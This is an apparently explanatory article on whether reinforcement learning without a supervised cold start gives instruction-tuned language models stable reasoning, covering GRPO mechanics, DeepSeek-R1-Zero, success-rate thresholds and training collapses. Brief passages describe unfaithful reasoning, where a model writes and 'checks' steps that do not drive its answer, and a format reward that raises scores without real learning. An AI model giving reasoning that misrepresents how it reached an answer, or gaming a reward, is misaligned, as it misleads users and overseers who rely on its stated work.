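# Does reinforcement learning without a supervised cold start give instruction-tuned language models stable reasoning?

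## What does it mean to skip the cold start, and what would count as stable?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long, before it answers. Developers usually build one by first fine-tuning an existing model on written examples of reasoning, a stage called the cold start. They then train it by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and each update makes the successful attempts more likely. Since early 2025, many research groups have skipped the cold start. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of models trained to search for information over many steps, found that half of the papers in its tables had skipped it for simplicity. The rest kept it and reported steadier early training.

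The two camps are hard to compare because they often start from different kinds of model and use both "cold start" and "stable" in more than one sense.

### How a model reaches the RL stage

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing a document but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions in the same style.

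Instruction tuning turns the base model into something that behaves like an assistant, mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and adjust the model to raise the probability of each token in the written response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. SFT therefore minimises −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the example response y after the prompt x. Preference tuning often follows, in which a second model, trained on human judgements, scores the assistant's responses. A cold start also uses SFT, but on worked reasoning or records of tool use instead of general requests.

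The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program sets the reward. Lambert, who helped to coin the term in 2024, gives the example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* of a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20. A short script extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the script runs unit tests. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, and the script does not check the steps that led to the answer. Standard instruction tuning passes over its data once or twice, while RLVR can return to the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes SFT as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste against a learned judge, and RLVR as teaching judgement against a program.

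Most of the experiments in this literature use one RL algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close variant. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts, and scores each one against the others. The score is the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a model makes four attempts at one maths problem and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5 instead.) Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct response and lowers it for every token in the others. The correct response's advantage is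 as large in magnitude as those of the three wrong ones combined. If all four attempts had failed, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

Two further terms in GRPO limit how much the model changes. The first clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a response. If the limit is 20%, making a successful response more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no additional gain. The second penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. GRPO estimates it from each sampled response as q/p − log(q/p) − 1, where p is the trained model's probability for the response and q is the reference model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal, about 0.19 when p is twice q, and about 0.64 when p is four times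 q.

The penalty constrains the model less than it appears to, because researchers can loosen or remove it. The company DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model in training, so a low KL in such a run is weak evidence that the model stayed close to the original. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a study of RL for mathematics, set the weight of the penalty to zero.

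Policy entropy is the other quantity researchers watch during a run (the "policy" is the model being trained). It measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. At each position, it equals −Σ p log p, summed over the possible tokens. Two tokens at 50% each give 0.69, while one at 99% and another at 1% give 0.06. Entropy tends to fall during RL because RL rewards what has already worked. When entropy is very low, the model keeps sampling nearly the same response, which leaves few different responses to compare. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, report that basic RL algorithms easily fall into this state, known as entropy collapse.

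### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the first cold start

The idea that RL might need no demonstrations owes most to two models that DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described both, and *Nature* published a longer version that September. The researchers trained the first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, without SFT. The base model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token. The reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between a pair of tags. The researchers prompted the model to reason before answering, but they did not tell it to reflect or suggest any strategy, because they wanted to see what would develop on its own.

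On AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the January text, and to 77.9% according to the later one. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek-AI also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. These counts are mainly evidence about style, and researchers still dispute whether the reflection is useful.

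DeepSeek left out SFT, arguing that human-written solutions tend to omit the rechecking and abandoned attempts that matter for reasoning, so a model that imitates them may never try either. Later work gives this argument some support. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a language model from scratch and applied RL directly to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. RL was effective very early and often matched SFT followed by RL. In Gibney's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (September 2025), one researcher said the evidence for "very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning" was fairly clear.

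DeepSeek-AI had first tried the same approach on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both became repetitive as their responses grew longer. R1-Zero's responses were unpleasant to read, despite its high scores. It mixed Chinese and English within one response, which the researchers attributed to a pretraining corpus made up mostly of those two languages. On IF-Eval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, it scored 46.6%, below its base model's 58.6%.

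The second model, DeepSeek-R1, was built to fix R1-Zero's problems. For its cold start, the researchers collected a few thousand examples by sampling solutions from R1-Zero and keeping those with correct answers and a readable format. Another model rewrote these in a consistent language and a conversational first person, and people checked the results. So the demonstrations that taught R1 to reason came largely from a model that had learned to reason without demonstrations. After the cold start, R1 went through RL, then SFT on about 800,000 examples, then more RL.

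DeepSeek published scores for the intermediate checkpoints, which show what the cold start did by itself.

| Checkpoint | IF-Eval | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: RL only | 46.6 | 77.9 | 88.1 |
| Cold start only | 71.7 | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| Cold start, then reasoning RL | 72.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| Final R1 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |

The cold start made the model better at following instructions. After the first round of RL, the model was still behind R1-Zero on both sets of competition problems, and the final R1 never caught up on the Chinese olympiad. But R1-Zero's training used about 101,000 GPU hours and R1's about 41,000, and R1's RL also included a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered coding scores in a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model. The results therefore don't prove that the cold start harms mathematics. The table does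 show that high scores didn't require the best-known cold start. In the longer text, DeepSeek-AI calls its motive for the cold start "primarily product-driven" because users preferred reasoning they could follow.

### Two meanings of "cold start"

The January text gives another motive, to avoid an "early unstable cold start phase" when RL begins from a base model. That sentence is directly under the heading "Cold Start", which refers to the supervised stage. Within a few lines, "cold start" therefore means both SFT and starting RL without SFT, and papers have since used the term in both senses.

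Papers use "cold start" in opposite senses. *InftyThink+* (2026), a paper on very long reasoning, has a section on reinforcement learning "without cold start", meaning without SFT. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), a paper on hateful memes, applies GRPO without SFT and calls this the "cold-start" setting. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025) likewise describes RL without prior SFT as starting "from a cold start". A search for "cold-start RL" will therefore find both papers that use SFT first and papers that skip it. The term has other meanings too. Verma has a chapter on the "cold-start problem" of a reward stuck at zero, and in recommender systems a cold-start item is one that no user has yet rated or watched.

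From here on, "cold start" means supervised training on reasoning or tool-use examples before RL, and "direct RL" means RL without that training.

Even with the meaning fixed, cold starts vary enormously in size. DeepSeek used thousands of examples. *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes using tens of millions for a model with 3 billion parameters, and disputes the common view that tens or hundreds of thousands are enough. *Hybrid Reinforcement* reports that Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, produced mixed-language and irrelevant text early in RL on mathematics. A cold start on 2,000 filtered examples of the model's own output steadied it. Because no stronger model contributed, this cold start could clean up the model's output but could hardly teach it a new way of reasoning. Skipping the cold start can therefore mean omitting anything from 2,000 self-written examples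 to 30 million curated ones.

### What an instruction-tuned model brings with it

R1-Zero began from a base model, whereas much of the later work on direct RL begins from an instruction-tuned model. This difference matters for two reasons.

The simpler reason is that an instruction-tuned model already has some of what DeepSeek's cold start supplied. It answers the question it is asked, stops when it has finished, and usually puts its answer in a box if told to. The reward program can then find the answer, so RL doesn't need to use its early steps to teach format.

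The less visible reason is that earlier tuning may have included training on reasoning. The best-documented case is Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba that many RL studies use as a starting point. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the full pipeline. A second stage of pretraining, on about 5 trillion tokens, raised the share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data. The team then gave the two largest models a cold start on long solutions written by an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, after discarding those with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guessing or mixed languages. Next, they ran GRPO on 3,995 problems, keeping entropy steady or slowly rising. This raised the 235-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 steps. Further SFT combined a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it responds, with a "non-thinking" mode,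 and a final round of RL covered more than 20 general tasks.

The smaller models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters plus one mixture-of-experts model of 30 billion, had a shorter training process. The Qwen team first trained them on responses that larger models had written in both modes, then trained them to match a larger Qwen3 model's token probabilities on responses they generated themselves. These are the sizes a university group can afford to train. If such a group applies GRPO to Qwen3-8B and reports RL "without SFT", it has skipped only its own SFT, because the model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning.

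Switching off the thinking mode does not undo this, because the weights stay the same. The switch inserts an empty thinking block at the start of the response, after which the model answers directly (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). Image-and-text models can also be trained on reasoning before RL. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of them that first went through SFT on worked reasoning and then distillation from a stronger teacher.

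Model names and loose uses of the word "base" make the problem worse. Qwen3-4B-Base has only been pretrained, while Qwen3-4B has also been post-trained, but their names differ only by a suffix. *LLM Reasoning for Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (2025) calls Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, the "base" model, meaning the starting model. DeepSeek's list of base models for distillation also includes Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

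Base models are not clean either. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the mathematics and code in the corpus had exposed DeepSeek-V3-Base to a good deal of reasoning. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before the first widely known reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. That is decent evidence that RL can work without leaked traces from reasoning models, at least on a model specialised in mathematics. (It also sits awkwardly with DeepSeek's earlier failure at 7 billion parameters, and suggests that what a model saw in pretraining may count for as much as its size.)

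If an instruction-tuned model has already had hidden supervision on reasoning, the success of direct RL cannot be attributed to RL alone. Failure on such a model is therefore stronger evidence against direct RL than success is for it, because the model already had a head start.

### Three kinds of stability

"Stable reasoning" can refer to the training run, to the model's conduct, or to the link between the written steps and the answer.

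A run is stable if it does not collapse. In a collapse, reward falls suddenly or permanently, usually amid malformed or meaningless output. *InftyThink+* reports a clear failure. Without the cold start, accuracy on mathematics problems rose through the first half of RL training and then dropped sharply, most of all on the harder AIME sets. The run with a cold start kept improving fairly steadily. Both runs would have looked stable at the halfway point, so the strength of a stability claim depends on how long the run lasted. Entropy and KL divergence may give early signs of trouble, but neither measures reasoning quality.

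Stability of conduct means keeping to a format and a procedure. Search engineers at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, wanted a model to judge how well a post matched a query in three prescribed steps, each ending with a score. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* reports that in preliminary experiments with direct RL, the model often failed to follow the steps. The paper calls this "unstable reasoning behaviors", which here does not mean a falling reward. Conduct can be unstable even while accuracy improves. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME climbed steadily over thousands of training steps while its responses switched between languages. Whether that counts as failure depends on the use, since the switching may not matter to someone who only wants the answer to a sum but will matter to an auditor who has to read the working.

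In the most demanding sense of "stable", the written reasoning continues to affect the answer. Hu and colleagues call reasoning unfaithful when it diverges from the model's internal computation. A model can write three steps, say it is checking them, and then give the answer it would have given anyway. RLVR in its basic form does not prevent this, because a script that compares only the final number with the correct answer gives the same reward whether or not the model used the steps it wrote. A smooth reward curve and perfect formatting can't rule it out either, so researchers have to intervene, for instance by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

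A cold start does not guarantee this kind of stability, and it can make instability harder to notice. DeepSeek-AI warns that R1's vivid first-person reasoning mostly reflects choices its engineers made when preparing the examples, and that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

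## When does an instruction-tuned model succeed often enough for RL to begin?

RL can only reinforce what a model already does some of the time. This limit is strict in GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same problem. Whether an instruction-tuned model can skip the cold start therefore depends first on how often it solves the training problems before RL.

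### Groups that teach nothing

A group of all successes gives GRPO no more training signal than the group of failures described earlier, because every reward again equals the mean. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the division gives 0 instead of an error. The KL penalty doesn't help at the first step, because the model and its reference are usually identical then.

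Close relatives of GRPO have the same problem. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) describes one called RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward and skips GRPO's division step. If all the rewards are equal, that difference is also zero.

Now let p be the model's chance of solving a given problem, and G the number of independent attempts in a group, each worth 1 or 0. All G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. What remains is the chance of a mixed group, the only kind that produces a learning signal:

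P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Chance of success, p | Mixed, G = 5 | Mixed, G = 8 | Mixed, G = 16 | Rollouts per mixed group, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% | about 104 |
| 0.1 | 41% | 57% | 81% | about 14 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% | about 8 |

When the success rate p is small, the chance of a mixed group is roughly G × p. Doubling the group size G doubles that chance but also doubles the number of rollouts, so each success still takes about as many rollouts to find. GRPO gives a single success among eight rollouts a large advantage, about +2.65, compared with about −0.38 for each failure, but such groups hardly ever occur when p is low.

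The independence assumption is reasonable for samples from one fixed model on one prompt. It fails if something outside the model affects the whole group, such as a search server outage. A more common mistake is to use a benchmark average as p, which is defined for a single problem. A model that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine has an average of 10%, but it produces no mixed groups, while the formula would give 57%. Because the formula's curve bends downwards, using an average for p always gives an upper limit on the share of mixed groups.

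### Where direct RL stalls

The clearest example of RL stalling comes from a biology puzzle. In *Cell-o1*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave a model 8 to 15 cells from one donor, each described by its most active genes, and a shuffled list of the same number of cell types. The model had to match every cell to its type. A perfect answer earned 1, a well-formed answer with any mistake earned 0, and a malformed answer earned −1. With eight cells, a random matching has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being correct.

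Before any training on the task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed the format on 94% of the 1,095 test puzzles and labelled 13.5% of the cells correctly, but it solved none of the puzzles. When Fang and colleagues ran RL without the cold start, reward did not improve and responses became much longer. They describe such runs as starting from a "purely pre-trained" model and report persistent formatting errors, so it may have been a base model. But an instruction-tuned model that solved no puzzles would have had little to learn from under the same reward.

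The format penalty means that GRPO can still update the model during this stall, because a group containing both malformed answers and wrong but correctly formatted ones has unequal rewards. If a model breaks the format 6% of the time, roughly 38% of its groups of eight will contain at least one malformed answer. In a group with one malformed answer and seven wrong ones, each wrong answer gets a positive advantage of about 0.38. Training then makes those incorrect cell labels more likely because they were correctly formatted. The average reward can rise to 0 this way without the model learning any biology.

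Training stalls less completely when the task is searching the web for obscure facts. *InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) trained Qwen3-14B to answer questions built from linked Wikipedia entries, with names and dates replaced by vague descriptions ("1992" became "early 1990s") so that one search would rarely be enough. OpenAI's o3 needed an average of about 20 tool calls per question. The cold start used 14,000 example searches by o3, and RL then used GRPO with eight attempts per question and a reward of 1 or 0.

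Qwen3-14B gained hardly any reward when RL began without the cold start, while the fine-tuned model improved. Without the cold start, the model learned to call tools more often, but it repeated queries more than the fine-tuned model did. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, it ended at 3.0% accuracy with 9.7 tool calls per question, compared with 10.0% and 33.5 calls for the fine-tuned model.

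This comparison probably favours the cold start, though. Zhang and colleagues selected their RL questions by giving the fine-tuned model four attempts at each and keeping those it answered correctly one to three times. If its true success rate on a question was between 25% and 75%, at least 90% of its groups of eight attempts would contain both correct and incorrect answers. The direct run appears to have used the same questions, which had not been matched to the untuned model's ability. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-14B to reason, so the model's slow start suggests that general reasoning training is not enough for long searches.

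Graph problems show the threshold within a single training run. In *G1*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 tasks, from counting the nodes in a network to isomorphic mapping (relabelling one network's nodes so that its connections match another's). On the hardest tasks, including isomorphic mapping, all five answers in a group were often wrong.

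The 7-billion-parameter model started at 57.4% accuracy on the tasks that Guo and colleagues class as easy and 3.3% on those they class as challenging. If we treat the rewards as binary, at most about 15% of its groups on the challenging tasks would have contained both successes and failures. A cold start on about 4,500 solutions written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct raised starting accuracy on these tasks to 11.0%, which raises the maximum share of mixed groups to about 44%. Direct RL without the cold start still raised accuracy on the challenging tasks to 13.7%, so the low starting rate slowed learning but did not prevent it.

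### Ways to raise the starting rate

The formatting habits from instruction tuning help most on mathematics, where the model has to give the reward program little more than a boxed number. A research agent also has to write tool calls with valid arguments, read the results and decide when to stop. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* says that cold-start data mainly teaches these agents the interface, and that RL then improves their decisions.

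In *Tool-Star*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to combine web search with running Python code. At the first step of RL, validation scores after a supervised cold start were about 0.375 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.29 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with less than 0.15 for an instruction-tuned model without a cold start. If these scores were success rates, a group of eight attempts would include both successes and failures about 98% of the time at 0.375 and about 73% of the time at 0.15. By that estimate, the model could have begun RL without the cold start, which mostly saved time.

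Demonstrations don't have to include reasoning to raise the starting rate. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give the cell labels directly, and it went from solving no puzzles to solving 24.8%. The choice of examples matters more than one might expect. In *InfoAgent*, fine-tuning on searches with fewer than ten tool calls gave 2.8% on BrowseComp before RL, while longer searches gave 7.1%. (The longer ones also taught the model to search until it ran out of room, which happened on 80% of the questions.)

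A format reward can help a model that often produces malformed output, because it gives different scores to responses that would otherwise all score zero. Once nearly every response is correctly formatted, the reward hardly distinguishes between them, and the model still needs to get some answers right.

Partial credit is more useful because it distinguishes between wrong answers, so the model can still learn from a group with no fully correct answer. For tasks whose answer is a set, Guo and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which is the number of items the answer and the solution share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If the solution is {2, 5, 7}, an answer of {2, 5} scores 2/3, {2, 9} scores 1/4 and {4} scores 0.

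Fang and colleagues' experiment on the cell puzzles can't separate the need for demonstrations from the effect of a harsh reward. They tried a reward that averaged per-cell and whole-puzzle accuracy, but only after a cold start, where it made little difference to test scores. A more direct test would start RL from an instruction-tuned model and reward each correctly labelled cell. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already got 13.5% of the cells right, so most groups would have had unequal rewards.

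Researchers can also choose easier problems or make the environment easier to use. The survey of research agents describes E2HQA, a dataset that starts from a simple question and repeatedly replaces names with clues, so each version takes more steps but keeps the same answer. Training could start with a version that the model sometimes solves. Other datasets for search agents, including WebSailor's, hide names and dates to defeat direct lookup, which lowers the model's starting success rate. Tool quality also matters. Even with a cold start, the *InfoAgent* model scored only 1.0% on BrowseComp when it trained and ran with a basic Wikipedia retriever, and 10.0% with the team's own search tool.

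Keeping easy problems in the training mix may limit what a model learns from hard ones. Guo and colleagues suspected that easy tasks dominated the training of their 3-billion-parameter model, so they ran RL on only the two hardest categories, again after a cold start. Accuracy on the challenging tasks was 17.4%, against 7.6% with the full mix. However, they also raised the group size from 5 to 16 and doubled the maximum response length. At the model's starting accuracy of 4.6%, the larger groups alone would raise the upper limit on the share of mixed groups from about 21% to 53%, so removing the easy tasks may explain only part of the gain.

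### What an instruction-tuned model can begin on its own

Sorted by starting score, the experiments show a fairly consistent pattern.

| Task and starting model | Before training | Direct RL | Cold start, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy graph tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.4 | 96.9 | 95.1 |
| Xbench-DeepSearch (Chinese web research), Qwen3-14B | 20.0 | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| Bamboogle (multi-step questions), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.8 | 40.8 | 52.5 |
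| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese version of BrowseComp), Qwen3-14B | 10.4 | 15.8 | 18.7 |
| Challenging graph tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.3 | 13.7 | 23.6 |
| BrowseComp, Qwen3-14B | 1.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Cell puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training; direct-RL checkpoint unclear | 0.0 | Reward did not improve | 32.9 |

When the model's starting score was above about 10%, direct RL reached at least three-quarters of the score that RL reached after a cold start. When the starting score was 3.3%, direct RL reached a little over half, and at 1.0% it reached less than a third. These are scores on test problems, which differed from the training problems, so they don't establish a universal cut-off. Bamboogle's scores also measure word overlap with the right answer, and its starting score comes from prompting the model to use tools. Dong and colleagues reserved for RL the questions that their data-generating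 model failed both with and without tools, which probably made direct RL look worse there.

An instruction-tuned model can usually begin RL without a supervised cold start on school and competition mathematics within its range, basic graph problems, and questions that take a few searches. It will struggle with searches that take dozens of steps, and it may never succeed when an all-or-nothing reward covers many linked decisions. The type of task is only a rough guide, because a larger model or a more lenient reward can raise the success rate on the same task enough for RL to begin. R1-Zero's base model had no instruction tuning, but its initial score of 15.6% on AIME was high enough to begin RL.

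RL can sometimes begin on long interactive tasks too. Petrenko and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks with software tools and unit tests check the final state. After training on only 90 tasks, the larger model reached 79% on the normal test set and 71% on the harder one. However, Alibaba had already given Qwen3-32B a cold start on reasoning, so this is evidence that a reasoning-tuned model can begin RL without demonstrations of the new task, but weaker evidence that an ordinary instruction-tuned model can.

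To decide whether a cold start is needed, a team can sample one group of answers per training problem from the untuned model and count the groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. This takes no gradient updates and avoids the error of relying on an average success rate. A low count predicts a slow start, in which reward stays flat because the model has too few successes to learn from. The count does not predict a later collapse. The *InftyThink+* run without a cold start would have passed this test, since its problems began only in the second half of training.

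## Why do some runs without a cold start collapse?

A model can start RL with plenty of mixed groups and still fail hundreds of steps later. One model ended up writing empty tool calls, another drifted towards random output, and others gave much the same response every time. These differences matter because a remedy for repetition, such as rewarding more varied output, could make randomness worse.

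### How a tool-using model stops using tools

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a collapse. The experiments started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba had already trained on larger models' reasoning. The tasks came from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software tools over several turns, for instance to price a flight, book it and fetch the invoice. The 300 training questions included 100 ordinary requests, 100 in which a necessary tool was missing and 100 in which the user left out a detail. The test added questions with very long contexts.

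A rollout earned a reward of 1 if the whole conversation passed two checks, one on the final state of the simulated systems and one on the calls the model made, and 0 otherwise. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 3.5% of the test questions. At that rate, at most about a quarter of its groups of eight rollouts would have contained both successes and failures, so it had little to learn from at the start.

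Under direct RL, this model's reward fell abruptly while its KL divergence rose sharply and stayed high. After 300 steps, it solved none of the test questions. Qwen3-1.7B was less erratic during training, but its score still fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

Models like these write tool calls with control tokens, special markers that open a call, close it and end the model's turn. Hao and colleagues sorted the outputs from each stage of training into four states:

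- A healthy tool call has matching opening and closing markers with a valid request between them.
- A healthy response is ordinary text that contains no tool markers and ends properly.
- Text pollution means that markers turn up in the wrong places, such as an end-of-turn marker inside a tool call or an opening tool marker at the end of a sentence.
- A collapsed output has almost no content. It is just an end-of-turn marker, sometimes with an opening tool marker before it.

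Early in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct kept its tool calls separate from its ordinary responses. Fragments of tool markers then began to appear in those responses, and eventually nearly all of its output was empty.

Hao and colleagues conclude that RL raised the probability of the control tokens far too much. Their counts show these tokens becoming dominant, but they did not test whether holding the tokens' probabilities down would stop the collapse. They therefore observed the amplification but only inferred that it caused the collapse.

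An empty call earns 0 like any other failure, so the reward doesn't directly favour empty output. The model may instead learn it from questions with a missing tool or detail. In some of those turns, the right move is to call nothing and ask the user, so successful rollouts may reinforce ending a turn without a call. Once most attempts are empty, every reward in a group is 0 and GRPO has no successes to reinforce. The KL penalty still pulls the model towards the reference model, but its weight in these runs was only 0.0001. The lack of successes and the weak penalty would explain why the model didn't recover, though nobody has tested this.

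### Does the model lose the skill or only the format?

If RL had destroyed the model's ability to use tools, changing the call format should not restore it. Hao and colleagues tested this on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark whose tools were new to the model. They ran the benchmark once in Qwen's own calling format, which they had also used for training, and once in ACEBench's format.

The collapsed Qwen2.5 model scored 0 in Qwen's format and 24.75 in ACEBench's. It could still call tools after the collapse, but not in Qwen's format.

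But the same model had scored 26.00 in ACEBench's format before any RL, so it had kept an old skill and showed no sign of a new one. That skill was also mostly limited to simple calls. On ACEBench's multi-turn questions, the model scored 0 in that format both before RL and after the collapse. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model kept any ability to plan several calls in a row, which RL was supposed to improve.

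### What supervision fixes and what it costs

Hao and colleagues then compared several ways of adding correct examples. The simplest was SFT before RL. They also tried replacing one of the eight rollouts in each group with a reference solution. In another method, they gave the model a hint for two of the eight rollouts and deleted the hint before the update.

Two other methods alternated rounds of SFT with rounds of RL. In one, the SFT rounds used reference solutions to questions on which every attempt had failed, the very questions that teach GRPO nothing. The other added written critiques of the model's attempts, which GPT-5 mini produced. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct were:

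| Training | BFCL-V3 | ACEBench, Qwen's format | ACEBench, its own format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 31.6 | 26.00 |
| Direct RL | 0.00 | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| SFT only | 16.75 | 24.1 | 0.00 |
| SFT, then RL | 17.25 | 6.5 | 0.00 |
| RL with reference solutions in each group | 1.50 | 23.2 | 25.75 |
| RL with hints | 0.00 | 0.0 | 22.50 |
| RL alternating with SFT on failed questions | 20.00 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
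| RL alternating with SFT on failures and critiques | 25.75 | 25.8 | 12.00 |

SFT before RL kept reward and KL divergence smooth. SFT on ToolACE, a separate tool-use dataset, worked about as well and also led to a final score of 17.25. But in this experiment, RL added only half a point to the score from SFT on BFCL-V3.

Putting correct examples inside the RL groups didn't prevent the collapse. Both methods train the model on text it would have been unlikely to write from the bare prompt, and KL divergence rose well above its level in plain RL. Hao and colleagues also suspect that the learning rate contributed, because the model trained on these examples at the RL rate, which was a tenth of the rate in the SFT stage.

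Alternating SFT and RL gave the best scores on BFCL-V3, but every method with an SFT stage did badly when the format changed. The model trained with SFT and then RL scored 0 in ACEBench's format, worse than the collapsed model, and the alternating methods kept less than half of the untrained model's score. So SFT helps a great deal if stability means staying in the training format, but direct RL did less damage to how well the skill carried over to another format, even in a run that had collapsed.

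This may be partly because SFT changes a model more than RL does. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a series of tasks and measured how far its weights moved. SFT typically moved them three to seven times as far as RL. That fits the pattern in Hao and colleagues' table, although the distance doesn't show which skills the model loses.

### When entropy explodes

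The collapse in *InftyThink+* looks different. Accuracy rose for half the run, then reward fell as the training loss spiked, and entropy shot up near the end. A second run with identical settings failed the same way, so the first collapse was not just bad luck. With a cold start, entropy stayed low.

A model choosing completely at random among 150,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 11.9, compared with 0.69 for an even choice between two. RL can raise entropy when it makes the tokens in failed responses less likely, because the probability they lose goes to other tokens, some of them nonsensical. If the model then samples those nonsensical tokens, more responses fail, which can raise entropy further. *InftyThink+* does not establish what triggered the collapse.

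The starting checkpoint makes this result less relevant to instruction-tuned models than it first appears. The two runs started from what is described only as "the vanilla model", and reportedly differed from the main experiments only in lacking the cold start. Most of the main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, and the others used Qwen3-4B-Base. If the collapsed runs started from the DeepSeek model, as seems likely, they skipped only a second cold start. The model had already been trained on a great many demonstrations of reasoning, so a lack of them can't explain the collapse.

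The paper's own explanation has a similar gap. In its method, a model reasons in rounds and writes a summary after each one, and the paper argues that a model can't produce usable summaries without a cold start. But the graphs label the collapsed runs "vanilla RL", the paper's term for ordinary reasoning in one continuous response. If that label is right, those runs needed no summaries, so poor summaries can't explain why they collapsed.

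Another possible cause is that most RL systems generate rollouts with one program and update the model with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. These differences can add up over thousands of tokens. To limit this, *InftyThink+* ignores tokens for which the ratio of the two probabilities falls outside the range from 0.5 to 5. The collapsed runs did the same, so large mismatches on individual tokens probably don't explain the collapse, though smaller ones could still have contributed.

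### When responses become too alike

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, found that the model sometimes collapsed into repeating itself. They applied direct RL to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on three small games. In Bandit, the model chooses between two options with different risks. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes around a grid and can't always undo a mistake. In Frozen Lake, it crosses slippery ice, so its moves sometimes go wrong. They also trained the 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

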